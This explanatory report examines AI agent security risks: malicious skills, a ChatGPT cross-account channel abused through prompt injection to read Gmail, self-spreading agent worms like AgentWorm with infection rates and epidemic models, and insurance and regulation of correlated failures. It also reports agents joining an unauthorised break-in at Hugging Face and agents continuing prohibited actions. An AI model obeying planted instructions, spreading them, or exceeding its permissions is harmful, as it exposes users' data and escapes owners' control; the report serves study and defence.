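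The three scanners Koc and colleagues compared examine a skill mainly by reading it, and none fully observes what an agent does when it uses the skill. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test in which methods that only read the skill or matched known malware missed up to 89% of certain malicious skills. The researchers who ran the test propose also running each skill in an isolated environment. This takes more resources than a scan, and a skill may be harmless during the test but cause harm afterwards.

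A harmless skill or agent can also depend on something harmful. Zheng and colleagues describe an attack in early 2026 on Axios, a widely used software library. The attacker stole a maintainer's publishing credentials and released a version that installed a remote-control program on Windows, Linux and macOS computers. Some copies of OpenClaw ran in an environment that included the library, and a security product found traces of the malicious code running on users' machines. This kind of software attack is old, but it matters more for an agent that already has access to its user's email and files, because the intruder may get the same access.

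### Isolation between customers

The cache faults that GRIEF found in open-source engines can break the isolation between customers. In 2026, Check Point Research, the research group of a security company, found a different isolation failure in ChatGPT and described it on 8 September in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*.

ChatGPT sometimes completes a task by writing code and running it in a container, a closed-off environment for programs. Containers for different accounts couldn't contact one another or connect directly to the internet. They needed to install ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them all fetch packages from one internal store.

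That store was the weak point because its items had labels for extra information, and a container could change some of these labels as well as read them. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the login details OpenAI supplied to each container already allowed this, so the researchers didn't have to steal a password or gain extra privileges. They wrote a value from one account's container and read it from another's, so the accounts could exchange data even though their containers had no direct connection.

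Theft through a channel between two accounts requires the victim's session to take part, so the attacker first needed to get an instruction into that session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that somebody has configured for others to use).

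The victim then asked ChatGPT an ordinary question. While answering it, ChatGPT retrieved a command that the attacker had left in the shared store, carried it out and left the result there for the attacker's account to read. In Check Point's demonstration, the result was email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. This all happened in a single turn of the conversation, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

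ChatGPT's visible answer looked normal. The only clue was a small label showing that ChatGPT had contacted Gmail, and Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the messages. The label might have alerted a careful user that something was wrong, but too late to stop ChatGPT from reading the messages.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get the instruction into each victim's ChatGPT session, and could then take only data that the session could already reach. A user who had connected no outside services could have the contents of a conversation stolen, but not their email. The shared store could have carried data from many accounts, so the number of victims would have depended largely on how many people used the attacker's custom GPT or opened the shared conversation.

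OpenAI shut down the internal store after Check Point reported the problem, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report. The fix closes this route between accounts, but ChatGPT could still follow a planted instruction. Account owners can limit the effect of such an instruction by disconnecting unused services or by setting ChatGPT to ask for approval before a connected app acts.

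Removing every unintended route out of a container is hard, because a useful container needs some contact with other systems. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* had described a different flaw in the same part of ChatGPT, through which a malicious prompt could send messages and uploaded files from the container to the public internet. In the September case, the data didn't have to leave OpenAI's systems, so blocking all internet traffic wouldn't have stopped it.

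Check Point demonstrated access to Gmail data, but there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw to steal from real users. Security Arsenal, a security blog, listed no reported misuse when it wrote about the finding, and Gulf News cautioned readers that the discovery didn't mean attackers were reading their accounts. As with ZombieAgent, the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI's records of the package store would probably show more.

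## Compromise that spreads from agent to agent

A self-spreading attack differs from malicious skills and the ChatGPT flaw that Check Point found because each compromised agent passes it on to others. In ordinary computing, a program that spreads by itself is called a worm. Between agents, what spreads is usually text, which each agent reads, follows and repeats.

### Persist, act and pass on

To spread widely and do lasting harm, an attack has to meet three conditions. It has to stay somewhere the agent will read again, or it ends when the agent's session does. It has to get the agent to do something harmful with its tools. And it has to get the agent to pass it on to another agent in a form that still works. The attack can spread without the harmful action, so an agent can pass it on without doing anything else that its owner might notice.

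In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) separated persistence from spread by changing a test agent's permissions. When the agent couldn't send messages, it stayed compromised but infected no other agent. When it couldn't write files, it could still pass the attack on, but the compromise didn't last. Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also left the agent unable to do its normal work.

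The first well-known example is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in 2024 and named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, each email assistant that processed the attacker's email leaked data and forwarded the attack to the next assistant. Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari demonstrated Prompt Infection, in which malicious instructions pass directly between the agents of a single system. Zha and Wang point out that neither attack persisted from one session to the next and both worked only in specific applications.

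### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, added persistence and tested the result on unmodified OpenClaw, the agent whose marketplace ClawHavoc targeted. Their preprint first appeared in March 2026 as ClawWorm. The researchers owned all the agents and ran them on an isolated network.

In each trial, an agent that the researchers had already compromised tried to infect a clean one. It had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the attack persisted, carried out its harmful action and spread. The researchers combined three ways of reaching the clean agent with three harmful actions and ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The attack succeeded in 63% of them.

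| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Skills were the most effective attack route, with a success rate of 82% compared with 51% and 55% for the other two. Attacks through skills succeeded in 53% of trials even against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. The researchers tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the rates may not apply to agents that use them.

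Agents didn't recover without help. In a separate set of 90 trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the attack was still present in all 90. They also ran 90 chains in which each newly infected agent tried to infect another, up to a limit of five steps. Chains averaged 3.0 to 4.8 steps, depending on how the attack travelled. They appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the easiest model to infect.

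With OpenClaw's existing optional sandbox turned on, the attack's success rate was zero for all four models tested. The sandbox runs an agent's tools in an isolated environment and discards any changes when the session ends, so the attack can't persist. Because Zhang and colleagues checked for onward spread in a fresh conversation, the result is weaker evidence that the sandbox would stop an attack that spreads before the first conversation ends.

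A more obvious precaution, restricting the commands an agent could run, stopped the harmful actions completely. But the attack still persisted in 75% of trials and spread in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. An owner who watched only for harmful actions would have thought the agent was safe.

To find out whether people use the sandbox, Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files that users had published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, 14 came from active deployments and 36 were backups of configurations that people had run. None had the sandbox turned on. The samples are small, and zero out of 36 is statistically compatible with a true share of almost 10%. People who publish their configurations may also be more or less careful than other users. Still, 29 of the 36 backups required a login, so their owners had given some thought to security but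 had not chosen the setting that would have stopped this attack.

### How far an outbreak could go

The trials involved a few agents at a time. To estimate how the attack would spread among the roughly 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues used a standard epidemiological model called susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS). In this model, every member of a population is either infected or open to infection, and those who recover can be infected again. This fits an agent whose owner removes the attack but leaves the settings unchanged. Researchers have applied epidemic models to computer viruses for decades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites early work by Kephart and White, who showed that an infection persists on a network only if contact is frequent enough relative to the rate of cure.

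In each cycle of interaction, each infected agent has k contacts, a share s of its contacts with clean agents leads to infection, and owners then clean up a share g of infected agents. At the start of an outbreak, almost every contact is clean, so one infected agent becomes about 1 + ks infected agents before clean-up and (1 + ks)(1 − g) after it. The outbreak grows if the number after clean-up is greater than 1.

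Zhang and colleagues convert these figures to continuous rates. Infection grows at a rate of ln(1 + ks) and clean-up proceeds at a rate of −ln(1 − g). Dividing one by the other gives the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects before its owner cleans it up:

R = ln(1 + ks) / −ln(1 − g)

As an outbreak grows, more contacts are with agents that are already infected. The number of infected agents levels off when each one infects, on average, one more before clean-up. This happens when the clean share has fallen to 1/R, so the long-run infected share is 1 − 1/R. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

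For Kimi-K2.5, s = 0.40. If each agent has five contacts per cycle and owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, R is about 21 and 95% of agents are infected in the long run. If owners instead clean up 50%, R falls to about 1.6 and the infected share to 37%. The paper also uses the label R₀ for a different quantity, k × s, which is the number of new infections in a single cycle and equals 2 in this example.

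Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean-up alone can't prevent a large outbreak, but they tested clean-up shares only up to 50%. By their formula, one infected agent becomes three in this example, so the outbreak shrinks if clean-up removes more than two of the three, or about 67%. For Minimax-M2.5, the easiest model to infect, the share would have to exceed 81%.

Reducing contact makes the task easier. The table keeps s at 0.40 and changes the number of contacts.

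| Contacts per cycle | Infected in the long run with 5% clean-up | Infected in the long run with 50% clean-up | Clean-up share needed to stop the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| 3 | 93% | 12% | 55% |
| 2 | 91% | none | 44% |
| 1 | 85% | none | 29% |
| 1 every ten cycles | none | none | 4% |

Cutting contacts from five to one ends the outbreak if clean-up is fast, but hardly helps if it is slow, because an infected agent then has about 20 cycles in which to infect others.

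Whether 67% is achievable depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the paper doesn't give in hours or days. Owners might manage to clean up two-thirds of infected agents in a week, but not by hand in ten minutes. The 67% also assumes that clean-up reaches agents infected earlier in the same cycle. If it reaches only agents infected before the cycle began, each infected agent still leaves two new ones per cycle, and no clean-up share is high enough to stop the spread.

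### Where the model could be wrong

Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per agent and call that number conservative, but they give no measurement of how many other agents a typical copy of OpenClaw interacts with. Many personal agents may interact mostly with their owners, while an agent in a busy group chat could interact with dozens of others.

The model also assumes uniform mixing, where any agent is equally likely to meet any other. An agent in a fixed team meets the same few teammates repeatedly, and once they are all infected it has nobody left to infect. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested the effect of network shape with teams of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief and the aim of spreading it, then checked whether the others had adopted it by the end. Adoption was much lower when the first agent could contact only one teammate, who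 then had to pass the belief on. Part of that drop may have come from the method, since the researchers had refined their messages on teams where the first agent could contact everyone.

Agents aren't equally vulnerable either. In the same experiments, a belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Agents with no assigned task were also easier to infect than those with one.

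Protected agents can also shield vulnerable ones. Suppose 60% of agents have a working sandbox and can't be infected. An agent with five contacts per cycle then meets only two vulnerable agents on average. With 50% clean-up, the outbreak in the example would die out, even though the other 40% of agents were as vulnerable as before. With 5% clean-up, more than 97% of agents would need protection to stop it. These figures assume that protected agents are spread evenly through the population. If a group of friends all used the default settings, their agents could still infect one another.

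Evidence on how well warnings protect an agent is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's standing instructions and found that it gave almost complete immunity. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that they then spent 15 rounds trying to defeat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the more than 150 versions they tried infected more than one agent in a chain. But in the AgentWorm trials, the strongest warning that OpenClaw users had published only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The two studies used different models and different attacks, and a request that looks like routine setup may be harder to recognise than a call to join a movement. A warning's success against one attack on one model is weak evidence that it will work against other attacks or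 on other models.

The laboratory success rates may be too high or too low for the model. The 40% rate for Kimi-K2.5 allows three attempts per contact, while the rate for a single attempt was 22%. With five contacts and 50% clean-up, using the lower rate would reduce the long-run infected share from 37% to about 7%. But the 40% counts only trials in which the harmful action also worked, and the attack can spread without that. Kimi-K2.5 passed the attack on in 55% of trials, and using that rate would raise the infected share to about 48%. With 5% clean-up, the infected share stays between 93% and 96% whichever rate is used.

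Zhang and colleagues expect an attack to spread more slowly in real use than in their tests. Real channels contain a lot of other conversation, and a person reading along might notice one agent asking another to change its configuration.

An attack can also degrade as agents pass it on. In the AgentWorm chains, agents sometimes reworded the attack, and it gradually became vaguer and less forceful. About 74% of steps with rewording succeeded, and at that rate roughly 22% of chains would complete all five steps. When agents passed the attack on without rewording it, 86% to 96% of steps succeeded.

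Rewording doesn't reliably stop a message from spreading between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed beliefs along chains of agents that met briefly and then lost their conversation history. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a note about the computer systems that the agents ran on. The altered messages infected new agents about as often as the originals. Xakep reports that in another test, four messages that called for a specific action all survived 20 steps, and some were better at infecting agents by the end. Rewording may therefore ruin an attacker's plan without stopping the spread. It can even help the attack, because the versions that agents repeat most readily survive.

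The SIS model probably overstates how easily agents are reinfected after clean-up. An owner who has just removed an attack has a good reason to change the agent's settings, and a developer who learns of an outbreak can release an update. If cleaned-up agents became immune, the outbreak would eventually run out of agents to infect. The 95% figure is better understood as the outcome if agents stay as vulnerable as they were before clean-up than as a forecast.

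### Spread across different frameworks

An attack that works on only one agent framework (the software around a model) can spread only among that framework's users. Zhang and colleagues adapted AgentWorm to a second framework, Hermes Agent, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. In May 2026, Zha and Wang showed an attack that crossed from one framework to another without being adapted to each.

They tested three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. Automated analysis of the source code found 31 places where text that an agent had stored could later return to its model's context. On each framework, a single message started a chain that infected three agents with no further human involvement. A chain of the same length also crossed between frameworks through a shared messaging channel. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions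 got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's instructions. An attacker therefore doesn't need direct access to an organisation's most powerful agent if a weaker one can send it messages.

The study shows that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. For most tests, it reports only whether the attack succeeded. But it gives a 100% success rate for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the number of trials, and developers have since released much more resistant models.

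Zha and Wang's proposed defence is based on the order of events. An agent has to read outside text all the time, and storing that text does no harm in itself. The danger comes when the stored text returns to the model while the agent is still able to do something risky. Their defence therefore labels text from outsiders, along with anything the model writes after reading it, and keeps the labels from one session to the next. Ordinary software enforces four rules, so the model doesn't have to recognise an attack:

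- Labelled text can't return to the model while the agent has risky permissions.
- The agent can't change its own core settings.
- Stored notes become trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format that leaves no room for new instructions.
- After the agent reads outside text, the software blocks risky actions or asks for approval.

Zha and Wang prove that no attack can persist and spread if these rules hold. The proof assumes that the software detects every relevant read and every risky action, that labels never get lost, that the agent starts in a clean state, and that the model can't remove labels. A real system could violate any of these assumptions.

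In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They say normal work continued, but they don't report how many tasks the agents completed. That number matters because the fourth rule affects many ordinary requests. For example, an email assistant that has just read a stranger's message would need approval to reply to it. The data-tracking defence that Choi and colleagues tested is similar in principle, and it cut the share of tasks completed by more than half.

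### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of planted instructions spreading an attack from agent to agent among real users. This excludes ordinary software worms, which can infect the computer an agent runs on without misleading the model. ClawHavoc had real victims, but its skills came from a marketplace and didn't copy themselves from agent to agent. The version of ZombieAgent that could spread through a user's contacts was a demonstration by researchers.

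The demonstration closest to everyday use involves Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy showed that when a source document contains hidden instructions, Copilot can follow them and copy them into the new document. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and that two attempts to fix it failed. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the attack still worked when Måløy published his findings on 28 July, 144 days after he first reported the problem.

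Willison (2026) calls the Word attack a full self-replicating worm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* defines a worm as something that replicates without human help, and the Word attack does not meet that definition because a person has to choose each infected document as a source. This makes it slower than AgentWorm. But people constantly reuse reports and templates, so it could still spread widely through an organisation.

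OpenAI has also found self-copying attacks in its own tests. It trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models and uses the results to make new models more resistant. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that in June GPT-Red found instructions that got an agent to do something harmful and then copy the instructions into an email or file. The examples OpenAI published in September show one agent making a copy, not a chain of infected agents, and the company saw no effects outside its simulations.

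Somebody has apparently tried using planted instructions against a real user's agent. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company Forever Security says it found instructions on a customer's computer for the agent to install malware and send out login tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and the article doesn't mention any spread to other agents.

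The largest real event in which agents influenced one another, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, began without an outside attacker. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that such episodes may work like an epidemic, in which one agent comes up with a forbidden strategy and others copy it. They acknowledge that the reports don't establish this, since the agents may have found the board independently or had the same information from the start.

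To test part of the idea, Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks, first in the normal way and then with a record of unsafe work already in progress. Across four model setups, the agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of the normal tasks and 40–95% of the tasks with the unsafe record. So an agent that almost never starts something harmful may readily continue it. But the researchers wrote the record into each agent's own history, and an agent might be more suspicious of the same material in a message from another agent. They also didn't test whether the agent would pass the strategy on to other agents.

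## How large the harm could be

The harm from an attack depends on what it does in each deployment as well as how many deployments it reaches. An instruction that makes 10,000 chatbots reply in German does almost no harm, while one that gets a single company's agent to send out its cloud credentials could cost millions of dollars. Any estimate of the total harm is very uncertain, but breaking it into factors shows which parts are based on measurements.

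### Five factors

For one attack, the expected loss is roughly

N × m × s × T × D

where N is the number of exposed deployments, m is the share of them that meet the attack on a given day, s is the attack success rate, T is the number of days before someone finds and fixes the flaw, and D is the average damage per compromised deployment. The formula works while most deployments remain uncompromised.

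Suppose 100,000 deployments share a flaw and one in 1,000 encounters an attack on it each day. If the attack works 4% of the time, it compromises four deployments a day, or 324 over the 81 days OpenAI took to fix ZombieAgent. At $500 each, the loss is $162,000. A fix after seven days would limit it to $14,000.

The average damage depends heavily on what a few of the compromised systems are allowed to do. If 1% of them can reach credentials whose theft costs the owner $1 million, the total rises from $162,000 to about $3.4 million. About 95% of that total comes from roughly three systems.

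| Factor | Some measurements | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed deployments | Roughly 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw | How many share a given flaw |
| Share that meet the attack | Planted prompts at about eight in every million web addresses searched | How often agents read those pages, or receive planted emails |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt in a competition | The rate for a persistent attacker against one product |
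| Time to repair | 81 days for ZombieAgent | How long the flaw existed before anyone reported it |
| Damage per compromise | Settings and permissions of some agents | The cost in money |

Of the five factors, the success rate is the best measured. The estimate of damage is the closest to a guess, because experiments usually stop once an agent has misbehaved and so don't measure how much harm a real owner would have suffered.

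Estimates of exposure are also uncertain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) states that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, but it also lists the share of agents that rely on the same three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks. The 80% is therefore probably best treated as a rough estimate of market share.

These uncertainties multiply. If each of the five factors could be three times higher or lower than its best guess, the highest estimate is about 59,000 times the lowest. The factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but a forecast in dollars would still mean little. The formula is more useful for comparing defences, because halving any one factor halves the expected loss whatever the others are.

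### The same average with a different worst case

Two groups of deployments with the same expected loss can have very different worst years. Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance of compromise in a year. If the compromises are independent, about ten happen each year, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. Now suppose the only danger is a flaw that all 1,000 share, and an attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting it across all of them in a given year. The average is still ten compromises a year, but the number in any one year is either zero or 1,000.

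| | Independent flaws | One common flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average compromises per year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of a year with none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Most compromises in 49 years out of 50 | 17 | 0 |
| Most compromises in 249 years out of 250 | 19 | 1,000 |

Real groups fall between the two. If n is the number of deployments, p is the chance that each is compromised, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two, the variance of the total number compromised is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 10.4 when ρ is 0.01, and to 31.6 when ρ is 0.1. A correlation too weak to notice in a handful of deployments can therefore account for most of the variance in a large group.

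Having more deployments makes the total yearly harm more predictable if they fail independently, but not if they all share the same flaw. With 100,000 independent deployments, the standard deviation of the total is about 3% of the average. If one flaw affects them all, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average.

Splitting the deployments among several models can make losing all of them less likely. If the 1,000 deployments are spread evenly over five models, each with its own independent 1% risk, the chance of losing all of them in a year falls to one in ten billion, but the chance of losing at least 200 rises to about 5%. The lower chance of total loss depends on the models having separate weaknesses, and the low SAR scores in groups of language models suggest that a few attacks may be enough to break most of a varied group.

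### Why insurers avoid the common flaw

An insurer collects many small premiums and pays a few large claims, which works well if the claims are independent. Suppose the 1,000 deployments belong to 1,000 customers and each compromise costs $1 million. The average cost is $10,000 per customer with either kind of flaw.

If the flaws are independent, an insurer that keeps $20 million available will run short in about 0.15% of years. If customers share one flaw, it needs $1 billion to be sure it can pay. If keeping money available costs 5% a year, that adds $1,000 to each premium in the first case and $50,000 in the second. Few customers would pay $60,000 to cover an average loss of $10,000.

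*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by applying six standard tests of whether a private insurer can cover a risk. The failure of a widely used foundation model passes two of them, because it is unpredictable and customers don't cause it deliberately. It partly passes a third, because insurers can partly assess its probability from providers' past incidents. It fails the other three because the losses aren't independent, the possible loss has no clear limit, and the premium would be too high.

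Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no product that covers the combined losses from such a failure. They worked from public material, mostly marketing and filings, so they can't say how an insurer would treat a particular claim.

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently protect themselves by excluding some shared failures, such as a large outage at a model provider, and by capping what each customer can claim, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. But many customers could claim at once, so a thousand policies with $10 million limits could still cost an insurer $10 billion.

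Many insurers may already carry this risk without having priced it. Trout and colleagues say that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning it comes from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion makes the insurer's position clearer but may leave a business with no cover.

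Leung and colleagues compare six possible remedies. Two already exist in a limited form. Some model providers promise to cover certain legal claims against their customers, and businesses can spread their work over more than one provider. The other four are mutual funds owned by groups of businesses, pools run by reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), catastrophe bonds and government guarantees. A catastrophe bond pays out when a defined event occurs, such as an earthquake above a certain strength. There is no accepted equivalent of that event for AI, since an outage at a provider may have little to do with how much its customers lose. A theft of data through a hidden flaw would be even harder to define.

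Trout and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Developers also rebuild much of the technology every few months, so an undiscovered flaw has less time to cause losses than a toxic building material does. But a backup mainly helps during an outage, and it can't recover private data that an agent has already sent to an attacker.

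In the paper's worst-case scenario, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimate rests on that analogy, and no AI incident has come close to this scale. Several of the paper's authors work for insurers or for a company that sells AI insurance.

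### Critical services and regulators

In a critical service, a shared flaw can do more harm than the same failures would if they happened separately. If one hospital's scheduling agent fails, neighbouring hospitals can take some of its patients, but if they all depend on the same agent and it fails everywhere at once, none has room to spare. Switching to a backup may also fail if every hospital switches to the same provider at once.

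Trout and colleagues say that today's protections, such as limiting requests or switching to a smaller model, mostly help individual organisations manage their own load. They suggest adding circuit breakers that could slow or isolate a whole population of agents, much as a stock exchange halts trading. Because many services would share a circuit breaker, a false alarm or malicious trigger could stop many healthy ones at once.

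The EU's AI Act sets special rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this threshold could miss a smaller system deeply built into critical infrastructure and catch a large model that few institutions depend on. They want regulators to consider the scale of the damage, whether it is reversible, how it could cascade, and harm to society beyond the sum of individual losses.

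Hacker and colleagues' criticism of the AI Act seems right for exploitation at scale. The small sentiment classifier with an unsafe file format, downloaded more than 655,000 times, would almost certainly fall far below the Act's threshold. Regulators can consider other factors, but Hacker and colleagues argue that these are still tied to the most advanced models.

The EU's Digital Services Act instead applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers are closer to what an attacker cares about, but they don't reflect what a system has permission to do. A chatbot with 50 million users could do less damage than an agent with access to 5,000 companies' payment systems.

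Regulators could also ask insurers and banks to test themselves against a failure at a major model provider. A UK parliamentary committee has called for such scenarios. Trout and colleagues agree, and want them to include estimates of the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. A shorter period could make a common flaw look safer than independent flaws, although it is more dangerous. In the example of 1,000 deployments, a test based on the number of compromises not exceeded in 49 years out of 50 would show 17 for independent flaws and none for the common flaw.

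### Counting exploited flaws

The most useful official record is the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers have used it. By late November 2026, the catalog contained at least nine flaws in three AI products.

Five of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog are in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents. CISA added the first in May 2025 and the second in March 2026 (Security Affairs, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). It added a third in May (The Hacker News, 2026) and two more in July and August (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow*, 2026; ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities*,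 2026).

Three of the flaws are in LiteLLM, a gateway that lets applications use models from many providers. Paganini's *BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026) reports the first, which CISA added in May 2026. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* covers the second, and the third followed in September. The ninth flaw is in MONAI Label, which helps people label medical images. CISA added it on 23 November, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026).

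The total of nine is a minimum, and it depends on what counts as an AI product. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) mentions LiteLLM alongside Starlette and Kestra, two general-purpose programs that AI developers also use. Including them would raise the total to at least eleven. The catalogue also doesn't give the number of victims, so one entry could represent a single break-in or thousands.

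Published vulnerabilities are far more numerous. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at Trend Micro, a company that sells security products, counts 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities published in 2025, or 4.42% of all vulnerabilities published that year. They used keywords and a language model to decide which ones were related to AI. Their total since 2018 is 6,086, but 51.4% of those are in graphics-chip drivers and other software for running hardware, which many people use for games or video.

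Such counts also reflect how hard people are looking. The yearly total jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mostly because Google ran security audits of one AI library, TensorFlow.

A low rate of confirmed exploitation is normal for software. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had 1,484 entries of all kinds at the end of 2025, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*, while Trend Micro's database held about 330,000 published flaws. So fewer than one published flaw in 200 was on CISA's list.

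It is hard to say whether attackers exploit AI products more or less than other software, because the available comparisons rest on few entries and on figures from different years. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a small firm's own count, lists 324 additions to the catalogue in 2026 up to 27 November. At least eight of them (2.5%) were in the three AI products, which is less than AI's 4.42% share of published flaws. The comparison reverses under a narrower definition. Tools and applications for language models accounted for only 1.6% of the flaws published in 2025, while Langflow and LiteLLM alone made up at least 2.2% of CISA's 2026 additions.

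The security company Expel gives a higher exploitation figure, 4.2% of the more than 1,250 AI-related flaws it tracks. This figure is little use as an estimate of how many flaws attackers have exploited, because Expel counts published demonstrations and predictions of future exploitation as evidence, along with real attacks. Some of its numbers are also inconsistent, with 82 LangChain flaws in one place and 55 in another.

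### Is the danger overstated?

The known harm is small compared with the warnings. Trout and colleagues argue for more AI insurance, but they acknowledge that security researchers, not criminals, found most of the documented vulnerabilities, and that attacks able to affect AI agents everywhere have only been demonstrated and have caused no major loss. ClawHavoc had real victims, but most of the instructions planted on the web are crude or fairly harmless.

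Sceptics can also point out that many "AI vulnerabilities" are ordinary bugs in software that involves AI. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for LLM-related software and found no kind of programming flaw specific to language models. The most common weakness was code injection. The flaws on CISA's list look similar. They include missing checks on who is making a request and ways to run unauthorised commands, both of which programmers have dealt with for decades.

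An ordinary software bug can do more damage in an AI product. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warns that an attacker with no account could use one of the Langflow flaws to run any code on a default installation. If that installation runs a company's agents, the attacker may get whatever access the agents have. Whether a flaw is an ordinary bug matters more for the repair than for the damage, because an update can completely remove a bug like this, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

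*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that most flaws in software built around language models are conventional, but that those that work through the model had on average 28.8% more "critical" severity ratings than the others. A critical rating describes what an attacker could do and doesn't show that anyone has done it.

CISA's catalogue is also a poor guide to attacks that work by misleading a model. It lists only flaws with CVE numbers, and a provider can often fix a flaw in a hosted assistant without requesting a number. A malicious skill isn't a flaw in a product, so the ClawHavoc skills wouldn't appear in the catalogue however many people installed them. The catalogue may therefore make ordinary bugs look like a larger share of the problem than they are.

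Poor visibility can't fully explain the lack of known victims, because people notice when money disappears from their accounts or a company's systems stop working. Undetected harm is more likely to be stolen data or slightly altered answers from AI systems than outages or large thefts of money.

The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence about correlated risk. In the common-flaw example, 99 years out of 100 pass without a compromise. Even if the yearly chance of a disaster were 50%, three years would pass without one one time in eight. Companies have used agents widely for only a few years, and those years are even weaker evidence about the future because the agents are changing so quickly.

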